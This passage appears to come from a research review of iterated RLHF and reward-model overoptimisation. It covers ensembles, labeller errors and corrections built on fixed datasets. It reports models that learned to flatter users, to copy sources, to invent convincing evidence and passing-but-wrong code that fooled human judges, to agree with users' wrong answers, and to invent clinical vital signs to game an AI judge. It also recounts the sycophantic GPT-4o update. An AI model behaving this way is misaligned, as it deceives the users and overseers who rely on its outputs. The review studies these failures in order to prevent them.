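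Plain iterative DPO scored about 9 points higher on AlpacaEval in Chen and colleagues' experiment than in Xie and colleagues', though both started from the same kind of Llama model. The two experiments used different preference models, among other differences. The gap was larger than the effect of any of the exploration bonuses.

Some of the gain may also come from length. XPO and SE-POPO produced answers about 4% longer than those from iterative DPO. A long answer has a lower total probability than a short one, so a bonus for making past outputs less probable can encourage longer answers. The SE-POPO experiments left out a term that might have counteracted this, because computing it would have required slow extra sampling.

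Modest evidence supports avoiding lopsided comparisons. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO with both outputs from the latest policy, and again with one output from the reference policy. After three rounds, the first policy beat the original model 91.2% of the time, and the second beat it 89.4% of the time.

The clearest gains came on tasks where the starting model rarely found a good answer. The GEB paper removed mathematics problems that the model Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with plain DPO solved 56.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 62–63% for the GEB versions. This fits the theory that deliberate exploration should help most when good outputs are rare. But a program checked the answers, so the experiment didn't test whether exploration bonuses use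 people's judgments efficiently.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong score

Choosing outputs by ensemble uncertainty can expose an error only where the ensemble's members disagree. The members learn from samples of the same labels and often share a base model, so they may all make the same mistake. The ten networks in Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble all take as input Gemini Nano's fixed representation of each response. If that representation didn't distinguish an invented statistic from a real one, none of the ten could learn the difference.

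Suppose all three ensemble members score the flattering answer 3 and the good answer 1. Each predicts that flattery will win 88% of the time, so they don't disagree, and a rule that selects pairs by disagreement will skip this one. Ordinary RL at β = 0.5 would raise flattery to about half of the policy's outputs, and labellers would almost certainly notice it. Accidental discovery through ordinary RL is therefore better at finding errors that all the ensemble members share, which are also the errors that do the most damage in RL.

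Double Thompson sampling can also find the flattering answer, because it looks for outputs that might be best as well as outputs the reward model is unsure about. Every ensemble member would score the flattering answer highest, so the rule would choose it whenever it appeared among the candidates. If the reference policy flatters 1% of the time and writes 100 candidates per prompt, at least one flattering answer appears for about 63% of prompts. A labeller who compared two random answers would see one only 2% of the time.

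Neither rule helps if every member scores the same output too low. The blunt but excellent answer would then get similarly low scores from all of them, and none would rank it first. XPO might find it, because its bonus favours unfamiliar outputs whatever their scores, but that bonus also favours gibberish.

None of these experiments measured how often the members of an ensemble share a large error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a related test of whether training on prompts where several AI judges disagree works better than training on random prompts. The design includes controls with similar initial scores, to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of choosing harder prompts, but the pilot has only the random comparison. The judges' average score also supplies the training labels, so the policy would learn any error they all share. Disagreement can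 show which outputs to check, but correcting a shared error requires a label from outside the ensemble.

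## Errors that labellers miss and loops that entrench them

In iterated RLHF, new human labels can correct errors shared by a whole ensemble of reward models, but labellers can make the same errors. If they rate a faulty output as highly as the reward model does, their labels confirm its high score, and further rounds make the fault more common.

### Summaries that copied their source

This happened in one of the experiments that most clearly favours fresh feedback. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained on continuous feedback beat those trained on labels collected beforehand, but they had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

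Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate human-written summaries before RL began. It copied whole sentences only 6% and 30% of the time, respectively, and lost 80% and 74% of its comparisons with the copier. But the copier, trained with 60,000 labels, lost 55% and 60% of its comparisons with a rule that takes the first three sentences of the text.

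The labellers had some reason for their choices. Their instructions told them to penalise information that wasn't in the text but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each of the two datasets. The copier's summaries contained only supported statements in 26 and 29 cases, compared with 6 and 6 for the original model and 11 and 20 for the policy that had first imitated human summaries. The original model already copied occasionally, and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying.

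However, accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers mainly checked whether a summary copied the text because this check is quick and let them work faster.

Live collection made this harder to catch. The labelling company tested its workers by mixing in examples on which several trusted labellers had agreed, but all those examples came from the original model. As the policy changed, the test examples looked less like the ones workers were labelling. A worker could therefore pass the tests while judging the trained policy's summaries by a shortcut.

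The labellers may also have shared a standard of their own. According to an appendix, they agreed with one another on 46% of Reddit summaries but with the researchers on only 38%. The evidence is weak, because the 38% figure has a margin of error of 5 points and is given as 46% in the paper's main text.

### Wrong answers that sound right

Copying is easy to spot once someone looks for it, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied errors that people miss even when looking for them. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether outputs from before and after RL were correct, with bonuses for correct judgments.

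For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. RL barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the judgments a good deal:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Errors in people's judgments | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
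|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

In the second row, people did worse than chance after RL. They used the full three minutes in both cases, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RL, so they weren't trying less hard.

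The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, while the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Programs became harder to read after training, so people relied more on testing them than on following their logic. The reward for programs was passing the two simplest tests, chosen to imitate the students' testing habits. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models that were rewarded for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs fooled people far less often.

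Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with that paper's training. On the question task, the reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but never the passage. The policy saw only the opening of the passage, which they estimate left out the information needed to answer in 86–88% of examples. The policy gained nothing from being right, so it could only learn to be persuasive. When they reran the training, it learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

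They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy that reasoned before answering, and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Without the passages, the newer policy learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend both choices. They say that popular training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the passage because real labellers have no time to check long documents.

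The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, at least on the question task. It weakens the evidence on premise 3 much less, because participants did have the passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers that came with a polished argument. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and tested only one of the three settings. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions were truncated, and they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

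Wen and colleagues ran only one round of training. If a developer had retrained the reward model on these judgments, the new labels would have marked most of the persuasive wrong answers as right.

#### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they attribute this to ratings from users rather than hired annotators. The best-known case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which used a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the usual evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update within days.

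A user who rates a reply may sincerely enjoy being told that a bad plan is brilliant. The harm comes later, or is obvious only to someone who reads many conversations and notices that the model calls every plan brilliant. More thumbs-up ratings would have made the flattery worse. The warnings came from testers and public complaints, which weren't part of the reward.

### What more rounds do to a shared mistake

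The three-answer example shows how this can build up. Suppose labellers misjudge the flattering answer and value it at 2, although its true reward is −2. They value the good answer correctly at 1, so they choose flattery over it 73% of the time. Suppose also that retraining works perfectly, and the reward model's scores match the labellers' values exactly. If each round continues from the previous policy, with β = 0.5 and the KL penalty measured from that policy, the optimal policies are:

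| | Flattering answers | Average value to labellers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Round 1 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Round 2 | 52% | 1.51 | −0.58 |
| Round 3 | 89% | 1.89 | −1.67 |

The first round improves the policy, because the good answer gains far more than the flattering one. After that, the policy gets worse while labellers report steady progress. Retraining the reward model doesn't fix this, because it already predicts people's choices as well as any model could.

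Restarting from the reference policy each round, which Wolf and colleagues recommend because overoptimised policies often fail to recover, would hold flattery at 12%. But a developer who sees ratings improve may also weaken the penalty, and a restarted policy at β = 0.25 flatters exactly as often as the round 2 policy above. Pooling labels from all rounds doesn't help either, because the old labels contain the same mistake.

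Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested repeated rounds of DPO with labels they knew to be unreliable. Small language models supervised larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. In one setting, a 7-billion-parameter policy first learned to imitate examples written by a 2-billion-parameter model. In each round after that, the policy wrote two new answers to each prompt, a classifier built from the small model labelled one as better, and DPO trained the policy on those labels.

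Fresh labels didn't make up for poor judgment. Although the labels always concerned the current policy's answers, DPO improved the starting model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. On the mathematics task, DPO did improve the same starting model when a judge checked answers against the correct solutions.

Only a narrow range of the KL penalty coefficient β gave any improvement. The policy overoptimised against the judge's errors when the penalty was too weak, and when it was too strong, the policy couldn't move far enough to unlearn the mistakes it had picked up from the small model's examples.

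Ye and colleagues found that the same kind of comparison works better when it is used to revise the training data. In their method, iterative label refinement, the judge compares an example in the data with an alternative written by the trained model. If the judge prefers the alternative, the alternative replaces the original, and a new model then learns to imitate the revised data. The method beat DPO on all three kinds of task, and also in a test where people working under time limits supplied the examples and comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model.

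A wrong choice in this method adds one bad example to a large dataset, whereas DPO can keep pushing the policy towards whatever the judge wrongly prefers. That may explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't show that every form of iterated RLHF would fail in the same way. It used no separate reward model, and its simulated judge had been trained to tell correct solutions from a small model's weaker attempts, which may have prepared it badly for a larger model's mistakes.

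### A reward model that learns from the policy's choices

Even if people label everything correctly, the policy still determines what they label. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that standard training can go wrong because it ignores this influence. They model iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and it responds by adjusting its parameters φ to fit labels on the policy's outputs.

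Write J for the policy's objective, which is expected reward minus the KL penalty, and L for the reward model's training loss. A change in θ affects J directly by changing which outputs the policy produces. It also affects J indirectly, because different outputs lead to a different reward model, which then scores the policy differently. The full gradient has a term for each effect:

full gradient = ∇θ J − (∇φ J)ᵀ × [∇²φφ L]⁻¹ × ∇²φθ L

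The first term is the ordinary policy gradient that PPO estimates, and the rest is the steering term. From right to left, its factors measure how a change in the policy shifts the gradient of the reward model's loss, how far the reward model's parameters move in response, and how much that movement changes the policy's reward. Standard iterated RLHF drops the steering term because it treats the reward model as fixed while the policy trains.

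The same idea gives a corrected reward for each output:

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here I is the change in the reward model's parameters if output y counts slightly more in its training, and g is the direction in which a change in those parameters raises the policy's average score fastest. Computing I exactly is too expensive for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore simplify the second term to the effect that training on an output has on that output's own score. With a squared-error loss, this becomes

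correction = −(r − U) × ‖∇φ r‖²

where U is the true reward. If the reward model overrates an output, retraining on it would lower its score, so the correction is negative. In the three-answer example the flattering answer scores 5 points too high. If the correction has a weight of 0.1 and the squared gradient is 5, the flattering answer loses 2.5 points and drops from 3 to 0.5, below the good answer's 1. The good answer already has the right score and loses nothing.

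The simplification counts only an output's effect on its own score, which saves computation and also removes an incentive to produce some bad outputs. The exact term favours any output whose label would make the retrained reward model score the policy's outputs higher, and that could include a bad output whose label happens to raise the scores of other bad outputs.

#### Why accurate labels may not be enough

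Gauthier and colleagues call the failure "alignment collapse" and say that retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits. But an accurate label on an overrated output should lower its score. An appendix describes a more plausible process, in which the policy is already exploiting a new error by the time the reward model corrects the old one.

This can go on indefinitely when a straight line is fitted to summary length. Labels on 600-word summaries tilt the line downwards. The shortest possible summary then scores highest, so the policy moves there, and the next labels tilt the line back up. This happens even though every label is correct, because no straight line can peak at 200 words.

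The toy experiments fit this explanation. Standard training drifted away from the best output when the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on a buffer of the 50 latest samples. This collapse largely disappeared with two layers of 256 units. It also largely disappeared when the small network kept training on every sample collected so far, although enlarging the buffer to 500 samples didn't reliably help. Collapse was therefore most likely when the reward model was too simple to fit the true reward or no longer trained on old samples.

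#### The test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also tried the correction on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of 500 prompts, the policy generated eight short answers and learned to imitate the one with the highest score. They then trained only the last layer of the reward model on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. A frozen copy of the original Llama model simulated the labeller.

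A larger language model then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions designed to invite false answers. When the correction used the simulated labeller's preferences, the corrected policy won 440 comparisons with standard iterated RLHF and lost 256, winning 63.2% of those with a winner. A practical version without those preferences, which estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update, won 242 (54.6%), lost 201 and tied 374. The reported one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the practical version's result, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

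The larger gain is hard to interpret because the correction with oracle access used the simulated labeller's scores for all eight candidates, while standard training used only the score for the chosen one. The labeller scored each answer by its probability under the original Llama model, so using more of its scores keeps the policy close to its starting point, much as a stronger KL penalty would.

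In the language-model test, the reward model could adjust only one layer and trained on only the latest comparisons, so it had neither of the features that prevented collapse in the toy experiments. The test also used a single random seed. It included no policy trained against a fixed reward model, so it can't show that the loop made anything worse. It is better evidence that a correction can improve one weak version of iterated RLHF than that iterated RLHF tends to collapse.

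### Labelling bad music

Repeated labelling can fail even when the labeller sees the faults clearly, as a small experiment by Gwern Branwen shows. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Branwen adapted the published code of Ziegler and colleagues to a small GPT-2 model that wrote folk tunes in a text notation. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Branwen ran about 23 rounds of training and rating and judged 7,429 pairs of tunes by ear, which took more than 40 hours.

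The policy kept collapsing into obviously bad tunes that repeated one note or a short phrase. Branwen rated them as bad, then compiled a long list of their patterns so that a script could automatically mark similar tunes as losers. Branwen also deliberately let the policy drift far from its starting point, hoping that labels on the resulting tunes would teach the reward model to penalize them. The policy found slight variations on those tunes instead. Strengthening the KL penalty delayed the collapse but made it more sudden.

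In a final blind test, Branwen preferred the trained policy's tunes to the original model's in only 93 of 210 comparisons.

This is a counterexample to premise 4, which requires that labels on a few bad outputs lower the scores of all outputs of that kind. The reward model seems to have learned that particular strings of notes were bad without learning that repetition was bad. Branwen noted that it appeared unable to learn the broader pattern.

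Several features of the experiment made that failure more likely. The reward model was tiny by current standards. The final dataset had 25,508 ratings, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had used up to 60,000 labels for summaries, which are arguably easier to judge than music. About 70% of Branwen's ratings came from the script, and Branwen worried that these had trained the reward model to detect broken notation instead of musical quality. Branwen also compared unrelated tunes. Tunes with the same opening would have differed in fewer ways, so each rating would have given more information about what made one better.

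The one sign of progress was that some later policies lasted as long as 9,000 training steps, while early ones collapsed within about 3,000. The extra labels may have corrected the reward-model errors that were easiest to exploit, but Branwen also changed the training settings.

### Larger reward models, pooled labels and help for labellers

The failures in the music experiment and in the toy experiments of Gauthier and colleagues have the same two remedies. A larger reward model is more likely to penalise repetition in general, and one trained on labels from every round is less likely to stop penalising an old fault as it learns to penalise a new one. Large developers already do both. Meta pooled every round's labels to train Llama 3's reward model, which was millions of times the size of the toy network that collapsed. The failures therefore show a risk with small reward models, or with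 ones that lose what they learned in earlier rounds, more than a risk with well-run loops.

Only better judgments of the summaries would have stopped the summarisers from copying. A larger reward model would have predicted the labellers' preference for copied sentences more accurately, and more labels would have made it more confident in that prediction.

Giving labellers more time is one way to get more accurate labels. In the question-answering study by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. People could judge these questions well, but not in three minutes. A developer can't take that much care over every label, but could do so for a small sample of each round's outputs and check whether the ordinary labels agree. The sample has to come from the latest policy, unlike the test examples that did not reveal copying.

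Other models could also help labellers. Wen and colleagues list several approaches: breaking a task into smaller parts, generating test cases for programs, having a model point out flaws, and having two models argue opposite sides. They caution that most research on these methods hasn't tested them on errors that mislead people. An automatic detector may be no substitute. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance at spotting wrong programs from their own RL-trained model.

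Giving labellers a different task may also help. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking them to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the best of several. Two labellers who disagree about which fault matters most may still agree that both faults are real. Labellers who have to name a summary's faults can also mention copying, which they can't do when choosing between four copied summaries.

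Labellers who do notice a problem need some way to report it. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a training run, just as a cord in Toyota's factories lets any worker stop the production line.

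## What a fixed dataset can do with constraints and corrections

Each round of careful labelling takes time and money. Many of the experiments that favour fresh labels compared them with an ordinary reward model that had little protection against overoptimisation. A developer who collects preferences only once can improve on that baseline by adding such protection, and may avoid much of the work of repeated labelling.

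### What it costs to keep asking

Collecting labels in batches avoids most of the trouble that Ziegler and colleagues had with software bugs and unnoticed labelling faults when they collected labels continuously. Other problems remain, including that labellers' standards can shift as the policy changes. In an early version of the project, people rated outputs from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the new outputs.

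Published label counts also understate how much labelling was done. Ziegler and colleagues counted only the labels they used, leaving out answers to the labelling company's test questions and work the company discarded. For a short training run, this uncounted labelling could easily exceed the reported amount.

A fixed dataset is also much easier to study. Two teams can train on the same pairs with different algorithms and random seeds, and any difference in the results comes from what they changed. When labels are collected in a loop, they cover the outputs of one series of policies, so a researcher who changes the algorithm gets different outputs and needs new labels.

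Few outsiders can afford those labels, and there is little public data to use instead. In the RLHF textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent releases of human preferences. Public data may be scarce partly because the default terms of labelling contracts often forbid buyers from releasing what they make with the data. So most researchers outside large companies have to get as much as they can from existing datasets.

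### Staying close and stopping early

The simplest protection is a stronger KL penalty, but it also limits improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, they had to raise the penalty coefficient β to 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and the final policy was significantly worse than one trained with a better reward and a β of 0.01.

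Early stopping has a similar limit. The developer saves the policy at intervals and keeps the best version, which avoids the later collapse but can't produce a better policy than training reached. The developer also can't tell from proxy reward which version is best. A second judge can help, like the stronger one in the rubric experiments of Yang and colleagues.

People can also judge the saved versions of the policy. About 200 comparisons can distinguish a 60% win rate from an even split fairly reliably. These are new labels on the policy's outputs, but choosing between saved versions requires far fewer of them than retraining a reward model.

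### Lowering the reward of doubtful outputs

Developers can use an ensemble to choose which outputs people should label, but they can also use it when nobody is available to label anything. They train several reward models and lower the reward of outputs on which the models disagree. Coste and colleagues tested two ways to do this:

lowest score: r(y) = the smallest of r₁(y), …, r_k(y)

uncertainty-weighted score: r(y) = average of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

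The constant λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Take the three reward models from the earlier example, which disagree about the flattering answer, and shift each one's scores so that the plain answer gets 0:

| | Plain | Good | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Average | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
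| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

The average still ranks flattery first, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy flatters 36% of the time. With either cautious score, it almost never flatters, and it gives the good answer more than 99% of the time.

The experiments mostly support this. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, differing only in their random seeds. They also ran tests with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among labellers. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious score led to overoptimisation, while the plain average did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a KL penalty with β = 0.01. That is a twentieth of the β that a single reward model needed, and it didn't noticeably reduce performance.

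This caution has a drawback that these tests don't measure. The ensemble's reward models may also disagree about an excellent answer of an unfamiliar kind, which then loses reward just as a bad one does. An exploration bonus would instead make that answer more likely.

Like choosing pairs by disagreement, cautious scores miss errors that all the ensemble members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of exploitation that survived for this reason. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even their members shared some errors. Consistent with this, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an averaged ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out and the policy approaches the one that is optimal for the members' average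 reward, including any bias they share.

Pretraining several models from scratch takes a great deal of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead puts several small scoring layers on top of one shared language model and takes the lowest score. This ensemble needs much less compute, but because its members share a language model, they probably share more errors than separately pretrained models would.

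### Reweighting the old comparisons

Another approach is to reweight the old labels, using the method that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama propose in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It multiplies the usual loss for a comparison between outputs A and B by the weight

w = (new A × new B) / (reference A × reference B)

where "new A" and "reference A" are the probabilities of A under the current policy and the policy that wrote the dataset.

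In the three-answer example, suppose people compared 100 pairs of answers from the reference policy, and the policy has since trained at β = 0.5. The pairs that contain two different kinds of answer get these weights:

| Pair | Old labels | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering and good | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Flattering and plain | 1 | 6.1 | 6 |
| Good and plain | 49 | 0.11 | 5 |

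The totals nearly match the 44, 6 and 5 pairs that people would see if they compared 100 pairs from the trained policy. On average, then, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh data, but one label now carries about 80% of the weight.

A set of 100 old pairs also has a 37% chance of including no comparison between a flattering answer and a good one. If it includes none, no choice of weights can supply the missing judgment.

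Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model approaches the best one for the current policy as the dataset grows. A language model gives every output some probability, so every kind of output eventually appears in the data. However, their bound on the error is proportional to the largest weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight doubles, the developer needs about four times as many labels for the same guarantee.

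#### Why the weights had to be flattened

The weights for whole outputs of a language model can be extremely large or small, because small changes in the probability of each token multiply together. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised each weight to the power 0.001 and limited it further. Raising to this power turns a weight of 45 into 1.004 and a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into 1.1, so the old labels in their language experiments probably counted much more equally than the formula implies.

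The method still improved the policies. In tests on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, a gold model rated the policy's summaries above the dataset's reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The gain was smaller for a chatbot built on a Qwen model, where the rate rose from 66.1% to 69.5%.

Much of this gain may come from another change. After each retraining, Ackermann and colleagues measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In single runs on the summaries, PPO scored 59.6%. Moving the reference without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain from the full method, which reached 71.7%. Simply weakening PPO's penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

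By contrast, Wolf and colleagues found that continuing from the latest policy was the worst choice, but their β was 0.0001, while Ackermann and colleagues used 0.05. A policy that has moved only a moderate distance is a much better starting point than one that has already collapsed. Neither experiment compared reweighted old labels with the same number of new ones, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit of new labels can come from reweighting old ones.

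### Adapting to new outputs without new labels

Weighting uses only outputs that people have compared. A policy's new outputs are free, however, and they carry some information even without labels. DIAL, the method that Wu and Choudhury describe in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, uses them to train a reward model with two parts on top of a shared language model:

1. The shared model turns each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
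2. A critic learns to tell the embeddings of labelled outputs from those of new, unlabelled ones.
3. The shared model changes its embeddings to make the critic's task harder.
4. A reward layer learns people's preferences from the labelled outputs alone.

If training succeeds, the embeddings keep what matters to people's choices and lose what merely distinguishes old outputs from new ones. Wu and Choudhury prove the bound

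error on new outputs ≤ error on old outputs + (K/2) × distance

where the distance measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution into the other, and K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar outputs. Steps 3 and 4 reduce the two terms on the right.

How well this works depends on how the new outputs differ from the old ones. Wu and Choudhury trained a reward model on people's preferences between English answers to legal questions, then tested it on Korean translations, which change the words but not much about what makes an answer good. DIAL raised the model's accuracy from 60% to 68%, almost matching the 69% of a model trained on labelled Korean answers.

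Adapting a reward model trained on ratings of short argument fragments to rate whole student essays was harder. The model's correlation with human ratings was 0.52 without adaptation, 0.58 with DIAL and 0.86 when trained on ratings of essays, so DIAL closed less than a fifth of the gap. A good essay needs qualities, such as structure, that a short fragment hardly shows.

Overoptimised outputs may be more like the essays than the translations. If the old data contains no flattering answers, DIAL can make the embeddings of flattering answers resemble those of good ones, but the data can't show whether people would consider the flattering answers good. DIAL might even remove the features that would let a reward model recognise flattery.

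*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* takes a related approach and also gives the reward model the policy's internal activity as the policy changes. This requires little extra computation, but again it adds information about the outputs without adding any about what people think of them.

### Spending a few labels well

Developers have several options between using a fixed dataset and running full rounds of human labelling. One is to have an AI judge label the policy's new outputs, which worked well for Guo and colleagues when the judge was good. But synthetic labels can also make results worse. One baseline in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the policy's own outputs, and it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests.

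#### People correct the doubtful cases

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines AI labels with a small number of human ones. GPT-4o first labels every pair in a dataset, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Labels it strongly agrees with are usually right, and the method automatically reverses those it strongly disagrees with because they are probably wrong. People label pairs from the doubtful region next to the reversed ones. The next reward model learns from the human labels, each counted four times, and from the AI labels that look most reliable, and then the process repeats.

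On Anthropic's dataset of chatbot conversations, this raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels for only 6% of the pairs (nearly 10,000). On Reddit summaries, labeling 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies then trained with DPO on the resulting labels did slightly better than policies trained on a full set of human labels. They beat the supervised model 58.1% of the time on conversations, compared with 55.7%, and 62.3% of the time on summaries, compared with 60.2%. Without human labels, five rounds of retraining left the reward model's accuracy at about 75%.

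The saving is less certain than it looks because the experiments collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues took the "human" answers from the existing datasets, after training a reward model on all the original human labels and reversing the 20–25% that contradicted its predictions. Preparing the answers therefore required a full set of human labels. The reversals also removed many of the choices that are hard for a reward model to learn, which probably made the task easier, so 6–7% may not be enough with real labellers.

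The method also looks for errors where the reward model and the AI judge disagree, so it can miss errors they share. If GPT-4o consistently preferred flattering answers, the reward model would learn to do the same, and those pairs would rank among the most reliable. The researchers have people check a few of the highest-ranked pairs, but fewer than one in a thousand. The method makes labels cheaper, but the pairs come from old datasets. A developer could apply it to new outputs in each round.

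#### Labels on outputs that a bad judge would reward

A developer who can collect only a few labels can also choose which outputs to label. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) start from the policy that would result from training against an uncorrected AI judge. They sample outputs from that policy, favouring the rarer ones, and get accurate labels for them. They use these labels to correct the judge, then train the original model against the corrected judge.

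In the simplest case, an output with probability p under the badly trained policy gets a share of the labels proportional to

p / (p + (1 − p) × exp(−S/β))

where S limits how wrong the judge could be about one output relative to another. Recall the fourth kind of answer in the budget example, which invents a figure and makes up only 0.5% of the badly trained policy's answers. If we treat each kind of answer as a single output, with β = 0.5 and S = 2, it gets 7% of the labels. If S is 5, which is the size of the actual error, each of the four kinds gets about a quarter. One batch can then reveal errors that repeated rounds might correct one after another.

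Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The original model answered wrongly 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement with the user, and training against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate stayed above 33% with 256 labels on the original model's answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 labels chosen by the formula. This method took about 450 samples to find every possible answer to the questions, compared with more than 14,000 when sampling from the original model.

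They also trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The AI judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, so the model could score well by inventing them. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The final policy invented three or more vital signs in 19.8% of its notes when those eight came from the original model, but in only 1.0% when they came from the new method, slightly less often than before training. A stronger AI model stood in for physicians, so the result shows that the choice of notes mattered, but not that eight notes would be enough for real experts.

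This developer collects labels only once, but must first train or approximate a policy optimized against the flawed judge to find out which outputs the judge would reward. The method is therefore much like a single round of iterated RLHF, with the labels spread more evenly over the policy's outputs.

### When one batch is enough

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the effects of two kinds of additional labels. More labels like the existing ones improve the reward model's fit to its training data, while labels on responses closer to the policy's outputs reduce the mismatch between that data and what the policy produces. The paper gives no rule for dividing a labelling budget between them, but the experiments suggest when each matters more.

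A fixed dataset is a good choice when the target is simple, as in the story tasks where old and fresh labels worked equally well. A few thousand comparisons may then teach the reward model nearly everything it needs. A fixed dataset also works well when the policy changes little, because its outputs stay close to the ones that people compared. An ensemble and a small KL penalty can deal with many of the remaining errors.

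Broad data also helps, and one can estimate how much is needed. If the reference policy produces a faulty kind of answer with a small probability p, a developer who labels random pairs needs about 25/p labels to get 50 that compare a faulty answer with another kind. That came to 2,500 labels in the three-answer example, but it is 250,000 for a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers. When a fault is that rare, it makes more sense to label the outputs of a policy that has learned to produce it. Data from several models can reduce the number of labels needed if one of them produces the fault more often.

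New labels are worth collecting when the policy has to change a lot, when its likely faults are rare in the old data, or when all the available reward models make the same mistake.

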